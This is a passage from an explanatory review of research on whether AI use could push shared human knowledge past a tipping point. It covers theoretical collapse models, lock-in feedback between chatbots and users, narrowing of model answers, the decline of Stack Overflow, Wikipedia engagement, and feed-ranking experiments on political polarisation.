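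Battu chose these parameters for illustration, and the time unit has no fixed length. If one unit were a year, a disturbance would take 12 weeks to halve without AI and seven years at an AI-use intensity of 0.58. AI use would have to rise very slowly for a rolling window to capture this slowdown.

The loss can still be reversed for some time after AI intensity crosses the critical level. Reducing intensity to 0.5 restores capacity only if capacity is still above 0.29, but removing AI completely works until capacity falls below 0.05. Starting from its level without AI, capacity would take about 32 time units to fall to 0.05 at an intensity of 0.6, and about 5 at full intensity. In this example, a late alarm could still be useful if people were willing to cut AI use enough.

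### Why the models disagree about a threshold

Both thresholds depend on exponents that nobody has measured. Collapse requires an ε above 4 in Acemoglu and colleagues' model and a γ above 1 in Battu's. If γ is below 1, capacity rebuilds most readily when it is low, and there is no collapse. The figure of 4 also depends on how closely public knowledge follows private effort. If public contributions fell with the square of effort, an ε above 2 would be enough.

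In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) call the elasticity of effort the pivotal unknown. They expect it to vary between fields, because licensing, liability and reputation give doctors and lawyers reasons to keep learning even when AI gives good answers. They suggest comparing teams or regions that received AI assistants at different times and tracking what each contributed in public.

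Kallel and El Louadi's design would measure how effort responds to AI, whereas the condition for collapse concerns how effort responds to its reward. They acknowledge that their design would not recover the underlying parameter. An experiment that randomly varied the reward for solving problems without AI would come closer.

Two other models give mixed results. In Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues' *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), human reasoning can decline smoothly, pass through a fold or start to oscillate, depending on the parameters. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes two stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which one occurs.

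In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a critical level of dependence on AI, but they place it at the steepest point of a smooth decline. In their equation for human ability, disturbances fade faster as dependence grows, the opposite of critical slowing down.

The clearest contrast is the model in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026), where people can either find out a fact for themselves at a cost c or ask an AI trained on what people write. Those who find out for themselves are always right and gain 1 − c, while those who ask gain a, the AI's accuracy. If a falls below 1 − c, more people find things out for themselves, and what they write makes the AI more accurate again. Accuracy therefore settles at 1 − c, or 70% when c is 0.3.

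In Le's model, knowledge does not collapse, but some people must keep learning for themselves. If 5% of facts change with each new AI model and copying is perfect, about 12% of the training text must come from these people. Le also shows that checking answers helps when the cost of checking is low. At a cost of 0.05, accuracy settles at about 93%.

The two models differ because Le assumes that finding out whether something is true takes the same effort and works equally well however little everyone else knows, while Acemoglu and colleagues assume that effort loses its value as shared knowledge disappears. Le's assumption suits a claim that a bridge has closed, which anyone nearby can check. The other assumption is more plausible for a claim about vaccine safety, because judging it requires knowing which studies and institutions to trust. If public discourse has a threshold of this kind, that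 threshold is more likely to apply to claims that people cannot check without shared background knowledge.

### Whether AI can add to general knowledge

In their basic model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the assumption most open to empirical challenge. They cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists generally. In a simplified law of motion, they include a term for AI's own contribution to general knowledge. If that contribution grows quickly enough with AI accuracy, shared knowledge rises instead of falling. AI could also help people turn private solutions into public documents, which would raise λ.

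Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated much of this objection in an extension on synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort. They add a fixed amount of AI-generated knowledge to people's contributions in every period, so general knowledge never falls to zero, even if people stop trying. But the highest and lowest levels at which it can settle both fall as AI advice becomes more accurate. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from their research centre at MIT, the Stone Center, says that public knowledge will still erode unless AI's contribution is very strong.

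The law of motion roughly shows how strong it must be. If T is nine times 1/Σ², general knowledge cannot fall below 90% of its maximum. If T is tiny and ε is above 4, a low stable state remains near √T/Σ. If Σ² is 0.1 and T is 0.001, that state is about 1% of the maximum, which would be a collapse for most purposes.

The reply's weakest assumption is that T stays fixed while AI advice improves. Better AI systems will probably raise both T and the quality of advice, and the outcome then depends on which effect grows faster.

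Mathematics is the clearest case in which AI does add to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices, and others that prove theorems with proof-checking software. They accept that such systems can produce real novelty, because a computer can verify the results.

The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is therefore false in mathematics. But computers can't check most public claims in this way. A proved theorem also stays true, so Σ² is close to zero in mathematics, while facts about elections, prices and epidemics keep changing. AI's mathematical results, including those of 2026, are therefore weak evidence of whether AI could replace the people who now keep public knowledge of such facts up to date.

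AI could also help by pooling what people know. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this prevents general knowledge from vanishing only if pooling improves fast enough as AI advice becomes more accurate. A companion paper, Acemoglu's *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), studies an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, no way of weighting its training data improves what people learn across a broad range of settings. This threshold applies to how fast the AI is retrained and is not a tipping point for society.

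### People who keep learning anyway

Acemoglu and colleagues also treat everyone as identical and replace the whole population each period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities include older experts who maintain knowledge for the sake of their students and professions, a motive that AI advice does not remove. Robbins notes that these experts would have the same effect in the equations as synthetic data, because they would keep contributing when everyone else stopped.

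The objection holds even if experts respond somewhat to rewards. Suppose a small group has an ε of 2 and everyone else has an ε of 6. As X falls towards zero, the small group's effort shrinks in proportion to X, while the upkeep shrinks in proportion to X², so at some low level the group can maintain the stock alone. A larger group can maintain a higher level, but a small group may preserve only a little knowledge, and a fold could still separate that state from a much better one.

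If AI removes beginners' reasons to learn, fewer of them will become experts, and the group that protects the stock of shared knowledge may shrink decades later.

### What to measure

| Model | Quantities to measure | What platforms record |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Accuracy of general knowledge; how effort responds to its reward | Public answers and edits |
| Nettasinghe and Zhao | Archive size and quality; human and AI skill; questions to AI | New pages, active editors and page views |
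| Battu | Performance on unfamiliar problems without AI; amount of exploration | Revisions and abandoned drafts or code |
| Le | AI accuracy in use; share of people who find out for themselves | Neither directly |

Platforms mostly record contributions, which could still show an early-warning signal. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, effort depends on the stock of general knowledge, so if the stock recovers slowly, contributions should too. But as Kallel and El Louadi point out, public contributions may fall only because people have moved the same discussions to private chats.

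It is also hard to tell from a contribution where the knowledge in it came from. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article without further help. A tool that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, although its substance came from the AI. A count of human-written articles would therefore overstate how much new knowledge people were adding.

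Some records could even be misleading. Battu describes people's current methods as a ball in a landscape of valleys, moved by random experimentation that weakens as adaptive capacity falls. If researchers tracked the methods people used, they would see the variance within a valley fall by about 43% as AI intensity rose from 0 to 0.58. Autocorrelation would stay the same, because the pull back towards familiar methods would not weaken. Researchers would usually interpret these results as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though capacity was close to its threshold.

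Battu suggests a more direct test for hysteresis, using an experiment instead of platform records. Researchers would bring randomly chosen groups to the same level of AI use by different routes, for example by having one group use AI heavily and then cut back. They would then give every group unfamiliar problems. If performance depended only on current AI use, there would be no sign of hysteresis. If the group that had cut back did worse, it might just need more time to recover, so researchers would have to keep testing it and see whether retraining closed the gap.

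## ChatGPT, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia: changes measured directly

An experiment on hysteresis would take years, so most evidence about how AI has affected shared knowledge comes from records of what people already ask, read and post. Researchers have mainly used these records to track levels and trends, such as the number of questions on a site each month. These trends can show whether and when a decline began, but they are much weaker evidence of whether there is a threshold, because the researchers did not measure how quickly anything recovers from a disturbance.

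Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) did start from a model with a threshold. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* studies lock-in, the lasting dominance of a belief that contrary evidence no longer shifts. Chatbots learn from what people write, people learn from chatbots, and later versions of the chatbots learn from what those people write. Someone who hears their own opinion back from a chatbot may mistake it for independent confirmation.

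### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, every person takes a new measurement with some random error and combines it with their earlier ones. They also consult the AI's estimate and give it a weight λ2, where 1 means they trust it as much as their own evidence. The AI forms its estimate from everyone else's, giving each person a weight λ1. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes theirs.

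Suppose the AI holds a piece of evidence with a weight of 1. Each person takes it over with a weight of λ2, and the AI then hears it from all N − 1 of them, so it comes back to the AI with a weight of

(N − 1)·λ1·λ2

If this product is 0.9, the echo fades. People end up counting the evidence about ten times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), which makes them overconfident, but new measurements keep arriving and their estimates still converge on the truth. If the product is above 1, each echo is stronger than the last, so the earliest measurements outweigh all later ones and the group grows more and more certain of a wrong value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth with probability 1 up to this threshold and probability 0 above it.

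With one AI and 100 people, the product exceeds 1 whenever both weights exceed 0.1. Lock-in can therefore happen even if the people and the AI each discount the other's confidence by almost 90%.

This is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons. First, larger groups do not cross the threshold automatically, because people tend to give each member of a large group less weight, as Qiu and colleagues note. If the AI gave each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the group would cross the threshold only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Second, the wrong value may be very close to the right one. With 101 agents and both weights at 0.11, the group would typically miss the truth by only 2 or 3% of the error in one person's measurement, because its estimate still averages many early measurements from 100 people. Lock-in would do more harm if everyone made the same early mistake,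 or if the truth changed later and the group could no longer respond.

This threshold should also produce critical slowing down. If the product is 0.5, a single false report loses half its weight after one round trip between the AI and the people. At 0.9 this takes about 7 round trips, and at 0.99 about 69. Qiu and colleagues used a loss of diversity as their sign of lock-in, partly because of what they saw in a simulation, and did not look for slowing down.

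### A hundred simulated people

The simulation used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI language model, to play 100 people and an authority. The simulated people treated the authority as an expert, but it only summarised what they had said. In each round, every simulated person read the summary and updated their opinion. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. One topic was whether population decline is good for future generations.

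Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents started in two camps, but after 200 rounds almost all were near 0.9. Opinions on all four topics ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and this result held across eight runs.

Lock-in requires beliefs to converge and to resist contrary evidence. The simulation could not test resistance because its agents never received new evidence, and Qiu and colleagues list that test as future work. The agents were copies of one model, so they shared a tendency to defer and habits of phrasing, which may account for some of the drift towards extremes. Repeating the runs with an authority that ignored the agents' statements would show how much the feedback loop contributed.

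### Diversity in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. If users and models reinforce each other's ideas, the range of ideas in users' messages should shrink, and shrink faster whenever a model version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The main analysis kept only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. For any two concepts, let t be the number of concepts in the smallest branch that contains both, and let T be the number in the whole tree. Then

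diversity = 1 − log(average of T/t) / log T

The average runs over random pairs of concepts. If all pairs are unrelated, t equals T and diversity is 1. If every concept is the same, diversity is 0.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose the tree has a million concepts and nearly all the concepts in a set of messages are unrelated, but one accounts for 3.2% of mentions. Two mentions picked at random will both be of that concept about once in a thousand times, which alone lowers diversity from 1 to 0.5. A few users who send many similar messages could therefore have a large effect. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use of the site. Their results were stronger with those conversations included, so repetitive use can evidently produce the same pattern as a feedback loop.

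They repeated the analysis with other measures of diversity, including topic entropy, which is high when messages are spread evenly over many topics, and a measure based on the depth of concepts in the tree. The table gives the direction of change at each update, with p-values for results that were not significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | GPT-3.5, first update | GPT-4 update | GPT-3.5, second update |
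|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Down | Down | Down |
| Depth in the tree | Down | Down | Down (p = 0.41) |
| Topic entropy | Down | Down | Up (p = 0.06) |

Qiu and colleagues describe these changes as sudden, sustained drops, but they tested for a change in the trend's slope at the date of each update. The loss from a slope change grows with time, so it can't be given as a single number. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users estimated that each update had a lasting effect on topic entropy, of about a seventh of a standard deviation of the variation that the analysis left unexplained. The effect was negative in all six versions of this analysis but statistically significant in only two.

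Over the whole year, the main measure of diversity fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. Qiu and colleagues suggest people may have learned to use chatbots for more purposes, and they call the evidence on the overall trend ambiguous.

The most obvious rival explanation is that a new version attracts different people. The analysis of active users partly addresses this by comparing each person with themselves, but the same person may also use a better model for different tasks. Four months of GPT-4 data are also missing, and anything else that changed at about the same time as an update could affect the trend. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why the changes occurred.

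Even a clear narrowing in the range of concepts people mention would not show that their opinions had converged, or that they had converged on something false. Two people who take opposite sides on abortion mention the same concepts, and a thousand people who share one false belief may mention many different ones.

### Narrower answers from the models

There is firmer evidence that the models' own answers have narrowed. *Narrowing the Horizon* compared eight families of openly available models before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. The researchers asked each model for a climate solution in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

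Mentions of renewable energy increased the most. The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned it were about 45 times those for a smaller model without post-training. The corresponding change in frequency is smaller. With that increase in odds, a topic that appeared in 10% of answers would appear in about 83%. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became much rarer. On poverty and homelessness, the models mentioned universal basic income more often and reform of landlords' practices less often.

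The pattern varied between models. Post-training made the open models mention nuclear energy less often, but low-cost models from leading companies mentioned it much more often. A model specialised in climate questions kept more of the original range.

The wording of the prompts probably exaggerates the narrowing. The prompts were requests for a one-sentence solution, often the "best" or "most promising" one, and a reader who asked for ten options would see more variety. The study compared model versions side by side rather than following them over time, so it cannot show that narrowing is getting worse. It also did not measure whether readers came to think of fewer solutions.

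### The fall in Stack Overflow questions

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has declined by far the most. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated how much of that decline ChatGPT caused. The site was already shrinking, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated ChatGPT's effect.

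One study compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics sites, chosen because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Subtracting the change at these sites from the change at Stack Overflow removes the effects of holidays and anything else that affected all five. The estimated fall in Stack Overflow posts averaged 15% over the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and was about 25% by the end. For questions alone, the average fall was 10%, and the evidence for it was weaker.

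del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the comparison sites too. The decline since then has been much larger. The table combines annual counts from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) with the share of developers who told Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) that they used AI tools.

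| Year | New questions | Change from previous year | Developers using AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% | 44% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% | 62% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% | 79% |

Users asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022 and about 207,000 in the peak month of March 2014 (Cornelißen 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*).

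The spread of AI tools does not fully account for the fall in questions. The share of developers not using these tools fell from 56% in 2023 to 21% in 2025. If only those developers had asked questions, and at the same rate as before, the number of questions would have fallen by just over 60%. It actually fell by 86%. The gap has several possible causes. The tools improved in those years, people who answer Stack Overflow's survey may not be typical developers, and people have less reason to contribute to a site with fewer visitors.

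Other events contributed to the decline. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg points to a 2023 strike by Stack Overflow's moderators and to changes in the site's policy on AI-written content. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) describes AI as speeding up the decline but not as its only cause.

### Lost knowledge or fewer repeated questions

If a chatbot answers a beginner's question that Stack Overflow users answered years ago, the public loses very little, so fewer questions on the site do not necessarily mean less knowledge.

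Early data gave little support to the idea that only such questions had disappeared. An estimate cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put duplicates at about 3% of posts, far too few to explain the decline. The share of downvoted questions stayed about the same, although it should have fallen if ChatGPT had mainly replaced poor questions. Posts by first-time users fell by 8% relative to the comparison sites, while posts by people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by about 22%.

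A longer study found a clearer difference between easy and hard questions. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from an average of a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. These categories are somewhat uncertain, since four trained raters all agreed on only 124 of 324 questions. But the code people included in their questions also became more complex.

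Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes, which is true of the share of questions that are advanced but not of their number. If the Python percentages apply to the whole site, users asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of roughly 86%. By September 2026, the site received fewer than 1,000 questions of any kind. Even if all of them were advanced and original, they would be a small fraction of the advanced questions people used to ask.

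The knowledge may still exist somewhere less visible. Stack Overflow's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that critics confuse a change in how people find knowledge with its disappearance. The site's archive of about 24 million questions remains online, and AI systems draw on it. But the archived answers don't cover software created after they were written. A programmer who solves a new problem with a chatbot usually leaves no public record, and, as Cornelißen notes, nobody can add a comment saying that the solution no longer works.

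People could also be sharing solutions elsewhere. *Coding Alone?* found that on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, individuals' output had become less closely linked to their participation in public exchange. On Reddit, however, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities where a chatbot could answer the questions with other communities, and its estimate rules out any decline larger than 3.4%. A decline like Stack Overflow's therefore did not happen everywhere that people ask each other for information.

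### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has changed far less. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) examined twelve language editions and found that page views fell significantly after ChatGPT's release only in the Swedish edition. The number of edits changed significantly in a few editions, but most of these were in languages of countries where ChatGPT was unavailable, so ChatGPT is an unlikely cause.

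Totals can hide losses in particular kinds of article. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 write a version of each of 2,206 popular, recently created articles. They compared articles that resembled the AI version with articles that did not, over the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. Among articles up to six months old, the similar ones lost about 29,000 views and about seven edits a month relative to the others, though the drop in edits was not significant at the 5% level. For articles more than ten months old, there was no clear effect on edits.

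The similar articles lost activity only relative to the dissimilar ones. Their views and edits hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, while those of the dissimilar articles rose. Lyu and colleagues interpret the gap as readers turning to ChatGPT for what it could provide. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown similarly. But GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, before most of these articles existed, so it must often have guessed their content from the title. The dissimilar articles may have included more about unexpected news, which attracts readers and editors for reasons unrelated to AI.

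More recently, PPC Land reports that human visits to Wikipedia fell by 8% in a year while total visits rose, because visits from automated programs that collect web pages grew by more than human visits fell. Anyone tracking only total visits would have missed the decline.

Fewer visits do not directly reduce what Wikipedia contains. Many readers only want a quick fact, and they can get it from an AI summary without any article getting worse. A slower and less certain risk is that people may become less willing to edit as fewer others read their work. Lyu and colleagues suggest that editors may react later than readers do, so a study that ended in November 2023 could not show whether this will happen.

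### A threshold, a step or a trend

Stack Overflow's decline is the best candidate for a tipping point, and a feedback loop could plausibly be driving it. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues link to the smaller audience for good answers. Fewer and slower answers would then give people another reason not to ask. The percentage decline has also grown every year since 2022, as it might if the site were losing the people who kept it going.

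But steadily improving AI would produce the same acceleration without any threshold, and the pattern across programming languages fits that explanation better. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues and Han and colleagues both found the steepest declines for widely used languages, for which AI had the most training data. If the site needed a minimum number of participants to survive, questions about rarely used languages should have disappeared first.

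Testing for hysteresis would require making AI less available and seeing whether questions returned to Stack Overflow. Even a national ban would be a poor test, because people can get around it. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, use of tools for bypassing blocks rose sharply.

An ordinary trend test was enough to detect this decline early. Before ChatGPT, weekly posts on Stack Overflow were falling by about 7,000 a year, or about 135 a week. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, they fell by about 20,000, or about 770 a week. If they fell at a constant rate over those six months, they were about 10% below the old trend after ten weeks, in early February 2023. The estimates by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues show a steady fall from about the eighth week. At ten weeks, a 50-week rolling window would still have consisted mostly of data from before ChatGPT.

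The theory gives no reason to expect warning signals before November 2022, because the main cause arrived suddenly from outside, as news of Michael Jackson's death did on Twitter. The site's long earlier decline could still have made it more fragile. Researchers could test this by checking whether activity had been recovering more slowly from holidays and other interruptions.

The newest data are unsuitable for such statistics because the counts are still being revised. In August 2026, PPC Land reported 1,076 questions for June and 1,442 for July, a rise of 34%. By late October, the same database showed 1,705 for June and 1,175 for July, a fall of 31%. These changes hardly affect a decline of 99%, but variance and autocorrelation depend on small monthly movements like the one the revisions reversed.

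None of the other series resembles the approach to a fold. Wikipedia's human traffic has declined modestly, WildChat covers one year with a gap in it, and the narrowing of climate answers is a difference between two stages of training.

Trend and change-point tests also have weaknesses. Han and colleagues used a Chow test, which checks whether two straight lines, one on each side of a chosen date, fit a series better than a single line. The usual version assumes that errors in neighbouring weeks are unrelated, and it can overstate the evidence for a break if they are related. A researcher who doesn't know the date of the break must test many dates, which requires a stricter significance threshold. To check whether a similar shift would have appeared anyway, Han and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on data from 2019 to 2022 and found none.

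A test can also detect a real break without identifying its cause. On Reddit, the gap between informational communities and the others jumped by about 40% in the summer of 2023, when many communities restricted posting to protest Reddit's new charges for access to its data. Only a comparison with something that AI has not affected can separate AI's effect from such events, and those comparisons are disappearing. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their comparison beyond the first half of 2023 because capable models had become available in Russia and China, and AI had become much better at mathematics.

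## Feed ranking: whether its effects on opinion can be reversed

Feed ranking, the automated choice of which posts each user of a social platform sees first, is easier to test than the effect of chatbots on Stack Overflow. Researchers can turn ranking off for some people and leave it on for others, but they can't take chatbots away from programmers to see whether their questions return to the site. Most of the feed-ranking experiments measured political attitudes, which are weak evidence of whether people believe true things. But they are among the few tests of whether the damage would outlast its cause, as people who warn of a tipping point usually assume.

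### Why polarisation might not reverse

Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, simulated 100 people in two equal parties. Each person has a position between −1 and 1 on ten issues. The positions start out random, so the parties do not differ at first. At each step, one person meets another and moves either towards or away from that person's positions, depending on the distance between them:

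D = β·(party distance) + (1 − β)·(issue distance)

Party distance is 0 within a party and 1 between parties. Issue distance runs from 0 for full agreement to 1 for the greatest possible disagreement, and β is the strength of party identity. The probability that the first person moves closer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(10·(D − 1 + α)))

where α is intolerance of disagreement.

Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.5. Two people from opposite parties typically start at an issue distance of about 0.2, so D is 0.6 and P is 73%. Most meetings therefore bring them closer, but a meeting that repels someone moves them roughly five times as far, so the parties drift apart. Suppose everyone stops caring about party once the issue distance has reached 0.9, so β falls to zero. D is still 0.9 and P is only 12%, because disagreement on the issues is enough to keep the two sides hostile. The same change at the start would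 have made P 99%.

In the full simulations, whether polarisation reversed depended on how intolerant people were. With intolerance (α) at 0.1, party identity had to fall far below the level at which polarisation had risen sharply before the parties came back together. With α at 0.3, they stayed apart even when party identity fell to zero.

Macy and colleagues also added a common threat, such as a pandemic, to their model as a new issue on which everyone at first agreed. If people gave the threat enough weight, it reunited even highly polarised groups. If they gave it too little, they soon split over the threat as well. At intermediate weights, runs with identical settings could end either way.

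The model has no platform or feed, and Macy and colleagues intended it for small groups in which everyone interacts, such as a legislature. They argue that leaving out the details of real institutions may reveal regularities that hold widely. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026) lists "over-universal claims" among the limitations of such research. *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) does report hysteresis in a model of a whole society. In that model, greater freedom to interact with similar people led to a divided state, and restricting that freedom again did not readily end the division.

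Macy and colleagues' result also depends on the assumption that people shift their opinions away from those they disagree with. The evidence for this is mixed. Polarisation rose in some field experiments that showed people more content from the other party and fell in others.

### Turning ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

For about three months around the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, while others kept the ranked one. The study covered 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But their political knowledge and affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the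 other party, did not change significantly. The study was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

Two companion experiments also left polarisation unchanged. One, described in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third. The other removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Those users then knew less about the news, because more of the reshared content had come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

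These users already had ranked feeds before the study, so the experiments measured what happens when ranking stops. If ranking had changed people's opinions years earlier and the change had lasted, turning it off would also have had no effect. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* similarly says that the results do not show that social media never created polarisation.

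The ranked feed was also unusual at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary changes to the feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate data set, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the study. The original study had reported 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the temporary changes caused the whole 24% drop, and the same drop occurred in the study's ranked feed, that feed would normally have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This estimate is rough because the two data sets defined untrustworthy content differently.

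### Moving hostile posts on X

A chronological feed changes many things at once, but in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how often people saw hostile political posts. They recruited 1,256 American X users who supported one of the two main parties and asked them to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving flagged posts down in one group's feeds and adding more of them to another group's feeds. Each group had its own control group.

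| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each effect equals about three years' change in American affective polarisation. The result for the first group matters more here because these people had been seeing hostile posts before the study, yet felt warmer towards the other party after a week with fewer of them. At least some hostility therefore falls quickly when its cause is reduced.

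Adding and removing hostile posts appeared to have similar-sized effects in opposite directions, but adding them changed exposure by a much smaller percentage. Adding posts therefore had more than four times as much effect per percentage change in exposure as removing them did. This could mean hostility is easier to create than to undo, but the uncertainty intervals are too wide to establish that. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment and did not test how long the effects lasted.

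A longer experiment found a smaller effect. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports on 9,386 people whose feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit were either reranked in one of five ways or left unchanged for six months around the 2024 election. The alternative rankings lowered affective polarisation by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. The 2020 experiments could easily have missed an effect that small.

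### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing reversibility. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that added other posts and reordered everything. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, so some people turned the algorithm on, some turned it off, and the rest kept their existing feed.

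The table gives average results for the four groups, in per cent.

| | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

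People who turned the algorithm on became more conservative, and after seven weeks they resembled those who had used it all along. People who turned it off hardly changed. Neither switch affected affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

Turning the algorithm on probably had a larger effect than turning it off, although a significant effect in one group and not in the other does not by itself show this. On an index of all the policy and news questions, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If that effect were fully reversible within seven weeks, turning the algorithm off should have moved people by −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 calculated from its p-value.

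Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users then followed those accounts. Posts from followed accounts still appear in a chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off does not remove them. To test this explanation, they examined what people would have seen in the chronological feed at the end of the study. That feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had turned the algorithm on than for people who had kept the chronological feed. This comparison used only the few hundred participants who let the researchers record their feeds.

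This is good evidence that the algorithm has a lasting effect on people's feeds, but weaker evidence that this effect explains their opinions. Turning the algorithm on raised the share of people following conservative accounts by about 4 percentage points, and the three political answers in the table by 5 to 7 points. Both figures are uncertain, but the increase in people following these accounts is probably too small to explain the whole shift in opinion.

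The comparison also involves different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who choose their own settings may differ in ways the survey did not measure. If they respond more strongly to a change of feed, the results would look asymmetric even if the algorithm had no lasting effect on anyone.

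A stronger test would turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. One randomly chosen group would keep a chronological feed, a second would use the algorithm for seven weeks and then return to the chronological feed, and a third would keep using the algorithm. If the second group's opinions came to match the first group's again, the effect would be reversible. The researchers could also ask half of the second group to unfollow the accounts they had started following, which would show how much those accounts affected their opinions.

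### Why a person can recover when a society cannot

Even if that test found a permanent effect, it would not show that a society has a tipping point. Suppose people never unfollow the accounts an algorithm introduced them to, and keep the opinions those accounts gave them. If the platform then removed the algorithm, new users would never acquire those opinions, and average opinion would slowly return to its earlier level as new users replaced old ones. The algorithm's effect would last as long as the old users stayed, even though this society has no threshold.

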